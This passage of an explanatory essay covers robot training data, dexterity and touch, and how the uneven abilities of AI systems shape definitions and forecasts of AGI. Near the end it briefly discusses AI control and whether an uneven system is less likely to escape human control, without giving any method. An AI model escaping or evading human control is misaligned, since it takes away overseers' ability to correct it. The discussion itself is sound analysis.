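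Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the estimate from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. It is easy to reproduce roughly for text. LeCun's recent figure for a language model's training data is 20 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and someone reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

20 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 250 = 6 × 10¹⁰ minutes, or about 114,000 years

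Converting the amount of data into a waiting time assumes that nobody will collect robot data any faster. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from Generalist, a company that builds models for robots, reported 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling objects, with more than 10,000 new hours every week. The table shows how long it would take to collect 100,000 years of data, or about 876 million hours, at various rates.

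| Collection rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours per week | about 1,700 years |
| 10,000 hours per week at first, doubling every year | about 11 years |
| 10,000 robots recording around the clock | 10 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on how fast data collection grows. Generalist wrote in November that its collection was accelerating, and by April 2026 it had more than half a million hours. That is at least 230,000 more hours in five months, or roughly 10,500 a week, which is close to the earlier rate.

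The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, but people need less. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, or less than two years, can already pick up most things in a kitchen, although humans have evolved a body and brain suited to the job. A robot that starts from a vision-language model doesn't have to relearn what a cup is. But a useful household robot may need far more reliable skills than it could learn from any existing data set. The true requirement could therefore be much lower or higher than 100,000 years.

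Hours, like bytes, are a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from data, since it learns less from a thousand hours of folding the same towel than from a thousand hours of varied housework. Black and colleagues varied the number of homes in one part of π0.5's training from 3 to 104 while holding the number of examples fixed, and average performance in new homes generally rose with the number of homes. With all 104, the robot did about as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. That result depended on the rest of the training data, without which even a model trained on the test homes did significantly worse.

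Goldberg's one-year figure covers only teleoperation. His company, Ambi Robotics, had also collected 22 years of data from robots sorting parcels, or 200,000 hours according to an MIT announcement for one of his talks. Including that data would reduce the ratio from 100,000 to about 4,500, but sorting parcels is only a small part of what a general-purpose robot would have to do. The announcement also describes the gap as "100,000x", which is easier to defend than a waiting time because it does not depend on a forecast.

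Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will arrive eventually but disagrees about when. He recommends that companies first combine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The data those robots recorded as they worked would then help them learn related skills. Ambi's parcel sorters and Waymo's taxis already do this, although people still help them with unusual cases. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

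### Learning from people's hands

Generalist addresses the data gap by recording people instead of robots. It gives workers low-cost wearable devices that capture what they do with their hands, and trains its base models on these recordings without any data from robots. Wearing a device is cheaper than operating a robot remotely, and people work at their normal speed. The recordings fit only loosely with Goldberg's definition of robot data, which requires video together with motor commands.

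Generalist reported that its models improved predictably with more recordings. The error in predicting the next movement on a task followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. Each tenfold increase in D therefore cuts the error by the same percentage, as with loss in language models. In the company's tests on real robots, where evaluators did not know which model they were scoring, models pretrained on more data also succeeded more often.

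Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist compares this with Moravec's observation that perception and movement take more computation than they seem to.

The announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". This probably means that companies can now buy more of the data they need, since under the company's own power law, more data still helps. Low prediction error doesn't guarantee success, because a tiny error at the moment of contact can ruin a task that otherwise went perfectly.

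Generalist's strongest results come from GEN-1, a model it released in April 2026. Developers adapted the model to each task with about one hour of data from the robot. The company reported these results itself.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

Only pretraining changes from the first column to the second, so the model learned something from recordings of people that carried over to a robot. The rise from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to attribute, because the company used practice on the robot, human guidance and new methods for running the model as well as more data and computation.

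Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical recordings rather than starting with a model that had learned from the web. If Generalist's figures are right, robots do not need web knowledge to be highly reliable at a few fixed tasks.

The company says that not all the tasks it tried reached a 99% success rate, and even 99% may not be enough. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so working continuously with 99% success, it would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail at about three.

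### Showing instead of telling

The next model needed much less preparation for a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes giving the robot a single recording, 3 to 12 seconds long, of someone doing a task, which the model then attempted without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten tasks, such as opening jars, pulling zips and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings, it succeeded 83% of the time.

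The ten updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that the model already had most of the skill. This resembles how some language models have a fact but do not use it until someone rewords the question.

The company chose demonstrations partly because many actions are hard to put into words. It says that showing someone how to join two Lego bricks is much easier than explaining it. This fits Collins's account of somatic tacit knowledge, or physical skill. But the announcement reports no comparison between demonstrations and careful written instructions for the same ten tasks, so it is unclear how much the instructions would have left out.

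Internet video would be a far larger source of data than wearable devices. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. However, recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is so difficult that he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Developers may not need exact measurements for everything. *Zero-WAM*, a model from August 2026, uses a video of a person to guide a robot through a task it has never trained on. The model learns to predict both the coming video and the movements. Its developers still call such unfamiliar tasks a central challenge.

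Simulation offers unlimited practice and works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects because friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to measure or model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

GEN-1.5 avoided this problem for some tasks. Developers gave it a demonstration recorded in a simulator, and the real robot carried out the task even though the model's pretraining included no simulated data. The simulation probably only had to show what to do, while the model's knowledge of contact and friction came from real recordings.

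Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Demonstrations alone would tend to limit a robot to the speed and skill of its teachers, but Generalist credits practice with making GEN-1 faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks. Practice requires a way to measure success, though, and failed attempts can break things.

### Brooks on touch

Companies such as Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoid robots mainly on videos of people using their hands. In response, the roboticist Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that more video would not make robots dexterous, because the recordings leave out touch, which matters most.

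Brooks argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text, engineers had already found ways to record and prepare the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand speech. Image networks used a structure modelled on the visual system of animals, and writing had already broken language into reusable parts. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

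He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies the human hand. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see normally and can still feel forces in her muscles.

The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before the movement is visible. A robot with only cameras can't detect the slip until the object visibly moves.

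The match experiment shows that touch makes a task much easier, but the woman eventually lit the match. She had also learned the skill with full sensation, so the videos don't show whether someone could learn it without touch. And one person lighting one match is not enough to estimate how many tasks depend this much on touch.

Brooks's point about missing information is a stronger argument than his history. No amount of computation can recover a sensation that left no trace in the recording. The history is weaker because a future system might need less data preparation, even if engineers always prepared the data carefully in the past.

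Recordings of movement do preserve some traces of touch. When a person wearing one of Generalist's devices feels a lid begin to loosen, they turn it differently, so the recorded movement reflects the sensation even if the device does not measure it. Text preserves grammar in a similar way, since people follow its rules without stating them. A robot could learn from such recordings how people usually open jars, but to adjust to a particular jar it would still need a way to detect resistance, such as a touch sensor, a measurement of the load on its motors or a camera.

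GEN-1's results show robots can reach 99% on some tasks that require careful handling. They do not settle the argument about touch, because Generalist says its models use sensors besides cameras but doesn't list them. Brooks would also object to the choice of tasks. He endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of 15 challenges that an eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot hangs up a shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fastens a button. In another, it cleans peanut butter off its own hand.

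Researchers are trying to collect the missing data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers control the robot's, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. The wearer feels some of the force at the joints, but not the full sensation at the fingertips.

Brooks thinks better sensors might still not be enough, because most robots learn the wrong kind of thing, a direct link from what they sense to what they do next. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. π0.5 partly meets this objection because it chooses a subtask before it moves, but it doesn't plan the details of contact.

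Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away". Both men have commercial interests, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells chips for training AI. Brooks's forecast covers only humanoids, so a pair of robot arms packing phones at a profit would not refute it.

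### Learning what an action will do

A vision-language-action model converts camera images directly into movements. LeCun would rather use a world model to compare the predicted results of several actions before the robot acts. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun worked there, applied this idea to a robot arm.

Meta first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. Like other JEPAs, the network learned to predict an abstract representation of the hidden parts of a video. This can teach it how objects usually move, but not what a robot's commands do, because ordinary videos contain no commands.

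The researchers then kept this network fixed and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It learned to predict how a command to the arm would change the representation of the scene. To use the system, someone supplies a picture of the desired result, and a program searches for the action that minimises:

distance = | predicted representation after the action − representation of the goal picture |

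Suppose the program considers moving the gripper left, right or forward, and the predicted distances from the goal are 5, 9 and 2. It moves the gripper forward, takes a new picture and searches again.

Meta reported that its system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The system trained on about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. This is evidence against the assumption that robots need as much data of their own as language models have text. The system learned most of what it needed from video, and the robot recordings taught it how commands relate to results.

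But the task was simple, and a picture of the goal is not always available. For example, nobody can photograph a tidied room before tidying it. Pictures also leave out some physical information, such as how tight a jar's lid is. V-JEPA 2 therefore supports LeCun's claim that video and prediction are a good way to learn about movement in space, but provides little evidence about the skills for which Brooks thinks touch is essential.

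### Robots in unfamiliar places

Company demonstrations show that robots can now do some housework in homes they were not trained in. In 2025, Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested the π0.5 model in the kitchens and bedrooms of three such homes. The company reported that the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The company's scoring gave partial credit for each step, so placing half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%, though a household might care more about how often the robot finished the job.

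The 2026 results are better in some ways, but they bear on a different question. GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on tasks for which its developers had collected an hour of data on the robot. GEN-1.5 needed only one short demonstration, but its tasks were brief and it failed in about two in five attempts. In both cases, Generalist chose the tasks, ran the tests and reported no outside replication.

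The evidence of practical success is stronger for Ambi's sorting machines and Waymo's taxis, because customers use them every day. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. But this figure also comes from the company, and the machines work in a place their builders designed for them.

There is much less independent evidence. In Butter-Bench, Andon Labs tested models it did not build, and the best succeeded in 40% of attempts. But the test took place in 2025 with a robot that had no arms, so it can't show whether a robot of late 2026 could put away the shopping in a stranger's kitchen. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning with human operators or in simulators, which is consistent with caution.

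An informative test would take place in homes or workplaces the developer had never visited, with tasks someone else had chosen. The testers would count every attempt and record each time a person intervened. They would also score whole jobs, because small failure rates at each step add up, as they do in multi-step mathematics problems. If the steps are independent and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time at each step would finish a 20-step job 82% of the time. At 83% per step, GEN-1.5's average after its brief training, it would finish about once in 40 attempts.

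## What do the positions imply for general competence?

How much a single failure matters depends on the job, which is one reason people disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people, unlike narrow AI such as a chess program. People who agree about every test score can still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they combine the scores by different rules.

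### Average, floor and usefulness

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores a model by averaging ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scores 57% overall, with 100% for mathematics and for reading and writing, 90% for general knowledge, 70% for reasoning about new problems, 60% for hearing, 40% each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, 30% for speed and 0% for storing new memories. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

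The choice of rule greatly changes how far GPT-5 appears to be from AGI. Fourati considers what would happen if its memory-storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. Applying three rules to the published scores gives:

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because he replaces zero scores with a tiny constant. A constant a thousand times smaller would halve that figure, so we can learn little about the model from it.

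The rules differ only in how close to the goal they place a system that hasn't reached it. No ability can score above 100%, so the average reaches 100% only when every ability does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their average can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would in effect have amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, and recommend publishing all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights and the method of combining scores are still a matter of choice, even when they affect the verdict.

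Morris and colleagues use the capability floor to set a system's level of AGI and treat strengths above it as peaks. The levels come from earlier work at Google DeepMind. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile. The 2025 edition of that work put existing systems at a lower level, "emerging". Todd agreed in early 2026 that they fell short, because they were worse than almost everyone at managing a project over several days, navigating websites and dealing with people trying to cheat them.

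A blind adult with ordinary general intelligence would fail a strict floor because they would score close to zero on visual processing. A sensible floor has to leave out some abilities or let people reach the same goal in another way. Deciding which abilities are essential brings back much of the disagreement the floor was meant to settle.

OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Todd took this to mean that employers would prefer an AI system to a person for almost any job, which he considered clearly untrue. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid economic tests because a narrow technology can be worth a great deal. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions without being intelligent.

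Mollick uses a narrower test. In his November 2026 post, he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. The word "most" also allows complete failure at some tasks. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI. He had already called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Jagged AGI in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He reasoned that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but that human experts still had to find out where they could be trusted.

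By September 2026, Mollick thought that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy with proper guidance, as he wrote in *The Overhang* on One Useful Thing. That would make them extremely useful, but it would not make them autonomous, which OpenAI's definition requires.

Excluding physical work settles part of the argument in advance. Toner observes that people used to define AGI as AI that could do everything a person can, and have drifted towards counting only cognitive tasks. An AI that met the newer definition would still be very uneven. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out six physical or sensory domains from the psychologists' list on which it draws. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives physical skill half the weight in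 its measure of generality:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system with full marks for cognition and no ability to sense or move would get 50%.

### How one weakness can govern a job

Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system gets nine of them right 99% of the time and the tenth right half the time. If the steps are independent and the system can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing the job is:

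0.99⁹ × 0.50 = 0.46

| Change | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Raise the nine strong steps to 99.9% | 50% |
| Raise the weak step to 90% | 82% |

If a system succeeds at one step of a ten-step job only 50% of the time, its chance of completing the job cannot exceed 50%, even if it performs the other nine steps perfectly. The system here fails at more than half of its jobs, even though its average success rate per step is 94%, which sounds close to competence.

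An average is still the right summary for some work. If the ten steps were separate questions from ten customers, the system would answer 9.4 of them correctly on average, and a wrong answer to one customer would not affect the others. The case for using the floor instead is strongest when every part of a job must be done correctly.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, one of Toner's examples, Claude managed a small shop in the company's office. It chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers about what they wanted. But it sometimes made up the address for electronic payments, so it could not receive the money, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. Giving the right payment address and checking costs aren't hard for a person, but a shop that gets them wrong loses money however well it does the rest.

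### Removing the weak step

The calculation assumes the job stays as it is and the AI does all of it. If a person who succeeds 99% of the time takes over the weak step, the chance of finishing rises from 46% to 90%. A tool that does the step perfectly would raise it to 91%. If the system can detect a failure and retry, allowing three independent attempts at the weak step would raise that step's success rate to 87.5% and the whole job's to 80%. Retrying doesn't help with errors like those on the car-wash question, where a model confidently gives a wrong answer.

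A human partner can cover for a system's weak step with little work only if people know which step it is. If they know that the system can't be trusted with payments, they can take over that one step, but if they know only that it fails somewhere, they have to check all ten. A large but predictable weakness can therefore take less work to manage than a smaller one that turns up in unexpected places. Mollick had asked for a business that needed 20 minutes of his time a month, and he thought he could make a real attempt at the one Fable 5.2 designed if people put in a few hours a week.

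Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a developer can compensate for missing long-term memory by putting a huge amount of text in front of the model, or for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. They argue that the underlying weakness remains and that the workaround fails when a task requires remembering days or weeks of experience. This is a good reason not to say that the model has long-term memory. The weakness matters less to an employer, who can pay for the whole system and only needs the workaround to hold up for the length of the job.

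Employers can also change the job. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey starts from economists' O-ring model, where one bad component ruins the product, as in the ten-step job. Coey expects employers to break up messy jobs and build new sequences of tasks at which AI succeeds every time. Existing jobs suit what people are good at, so a system that can't fill one may still do well in a process designed around its strengths.

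Adapting to AI may take a long time. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares it with the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to develop the alternative of sending power wherever it was needed and rearranging the factory around the assembly line. Software is easier to rearrange than a factory, but Narayanan expects changes to organisations, training and law to take decades again.

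Some weak steps can disappear much faster. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a system. Solving it can open up an entire category of work at once. The jump from 46% to 82% is a small example. But some bottlenecks, such as clinical trials and drug approval, are not failures of AI.

Whether a weak step matters also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan uses this to explain why AI tools that write research reports had been more useful than ones that shop online. A reader can ignore a bad report, but a bad purchase costs money. Suppose a finished job saves $100 of labour and the system has a 46% chance of success. It is then worth using as long as a failure costs less than about $84. The same abilities can therefore be valuable in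 one business and worthless in another, so usefulness is a poor measure of intelligence, though it is a good guide to what companies will do.

### Four possible combinations

Whether gaps narrow with scale and whether text suffices are separate questions, so their answers can combine in four ways. "Text suffices" means that a model can learn what it needs to know about practical work from writing, though a robot would still need sensors, motors and some way to control them.

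| Combination | Computer-based work | Physical work | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps narrow, text suffices | AI takes over whole remote jobs | Robots need data mainly for controlling their bodies | People fill gaps only briefly |
| Gaps narrow, text does not suffice | Most office work evens out, but advice on hands-on work waits for other kinds of data | Progress depends on collecting data about movement and touch | People supply practical experience until machines acquire it |
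| Gaps persist, text suffices | AI excels at work that software can check and makes odd mistakes elsewhere | Robots know what to do but apply the knowledge unreliably in new places | People check and repair AI's work for many years |
| Gaps persist, text does not suffice | AI makes odd mistakes and also gives poor advice on hands-on work | Companies automate one task at a time, each with its own data | People keep most hands-on work and much of the checking |

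Aschenbrenner comes closest to holding both that the gaps between abilities narrow with scale and that training on text is enough. He draws a straight line from preschooler to automated researcher, and on it he expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire for almost any job done from home. But his argument concerns computing power and does not require text alone to be enough. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with even abilities might replace few people while it is slightly worse or more expensive than they are, then replace many at once when it becomes better value.

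LeCun also expects gaps to close eventually, but through systems that learn from video rather than from text alone.

Sutskever's statements fit the opposite combination, at least for existing models. He says that text teaches a network about the world, but that these models generalise poorly. On this view, more video would not fix mistakes like the one about the car wash, though better ways of learning might.

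Toner comes closest to expecting both that gaps in ability will persist and that text does not supply some knowledge, since she doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise her husband in his laboratory. Brooks holds a similar view about dexterity. Toner's position is about the coming years rather than the eventual outcome, so she and LeCun could both be right.

If gaps persist, Morris and colleagues expect AI to work alongside people more often than it replaces them, because people keep an advantage where AI is weak. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* cites the pocket calculator as a precedent, since it was far faster than any accountant at arithmetic but did not replace accountants. This is only partly reassuring, because a calculator's abilities stayed the same, while the next version of a language model may do well at a step the current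 one does badly.

### Toner's case and the reply

Toner explains her view with a box of fluid that is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. Anyone who knows some physics can predict that the fluid will end up at one even temperature. Before then, a molecule in the box would encounter swirls and long-lasting hot and cold patches. In AI, the swirls correspond to the order in which abilities arrive. That order affects who gains power, who loses work and who can respond, and those people then influence how AI develops.

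She also doubts that AI will master "anything you can do remotely" all at once. An event planner can do most of the job online, but does it better after walking through the venue and getting to know the suppliers. A model that can keep one person company by text may be years away from running a video call among several people who want different things. Machines can already make and test some new materials, because mixing a powder and measuring its properties are easy to automate, but research that depends on building and adjusting equipment is much harder to automate.

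People who think unevenness is temporary can accept all these examples, because they expect automated AI research to remove the weaknesses. Todd thinks automated AI research has about a 25% chance of arriving before 2029 and could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he acknowledges that recursive self-improvement could break the pattern of past technologies.

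The positions differ mainly on how long weak abilities will take to catch up with strong ones. If they take less than a year, few organisations will have time to reorganise around the difference, and planning for human-AI teams would be wasted effort. If they take 20 years, most of AI's effects on working lives will come from uneven systems. METR's estimate that computer use lags about two years behind software falls between these cases, but it covers only one weak area.

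### What unevenness does to forecasts

If AGI requires every necessary ability to reach a minimum level, then forecasting AGI means forecasting when the last of those abilities will reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such abilities and each has an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If they all depend on the same progress and arrive together, the chance of having all ten by 2030 is 80%. If they are independent, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, although at least one is almost certain to have arrived by then. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability for each ability and still differ by a factor of about seven on the probability of AGI.

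Extrapolating from an average can also mislead, because the abilities it combines improve at different rates. The total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But mathematics and reading had already reached their maximum scores, and memory storage, which accounts for ten of the remaining points, had not improved.

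More specific forecasts avoid some of these problems. Todd prefers to ask when AI will automate coding, AI research, most remote work or the production of its own chips and power supplies, since each could have large effects whether or not the system is general. Toner prefers to ask how strange things will get, and how soon.

### Dangerous peaks and misleading tests

An AI doesn't have to be generally competent to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues say that "Pandemic AI", which could engineer a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or banks, might arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues warn that tracking only the capability floor could miss dangerous peaks in individual abilities. They would track both the floor and the peaks, because they expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely.

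Gaps in a system's abilities offer some protection, because an attack usually requires several skills. A system that lacks one of them may need a person's help, which gives people a chance to intervene. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may therefore be less likely to escape human control than an even one. They also describe a danger of unevenness, which is that a system could have great technical power but too little common sense to foresee the results of its actions. Which effect is larger depends on which abilities are weak.

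The protection also depends on who is using the system. The novices in the laboratory trial rarely completed the tasks, even with models that had extensive knowledge of virology. A trained virologist could supply the practical skill they lacked, just as a human partner raises the success rate on the ten-step job from 46% to 90%. A trial with novices therefore doesn't show how much a model would help an expert with bad intentions.

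Toner wants people to push defensive uses of AI forward now, including safety research, biological defence and computer security, because these could end up among its weak areas if progress stays uneven. If all abilities rose together, developers could wait for better AI before using it for these purposes. If people and AI systems keep working in teams, that would also favour AI control, in which people and other AI systems monitor and restrict a powerful model they do not fully trust.

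Unevenness also makes a strong test result less informative. If we treat Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks as an ordinary correlation and assume bell curves, a model two standard deviations above average on one test should score about 1.5 above average on another, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 2.8. The first score is a fair guide to how the model ranks among other models on the second test, but it doesn't establish that the model can do the second task, because every model may be bad at it.

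When people judge one another, they rely on the assumption that someone who can do hard tasks can also do simple ones. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also read a clock and notice that a patient has left the room, so the exam doesn't have to cover those skills. Coey worries that AI may be uneven in ways that institutions built for people can't handle. A hospital that wants to use a model would have to test the simple steps as well as the hard ones.
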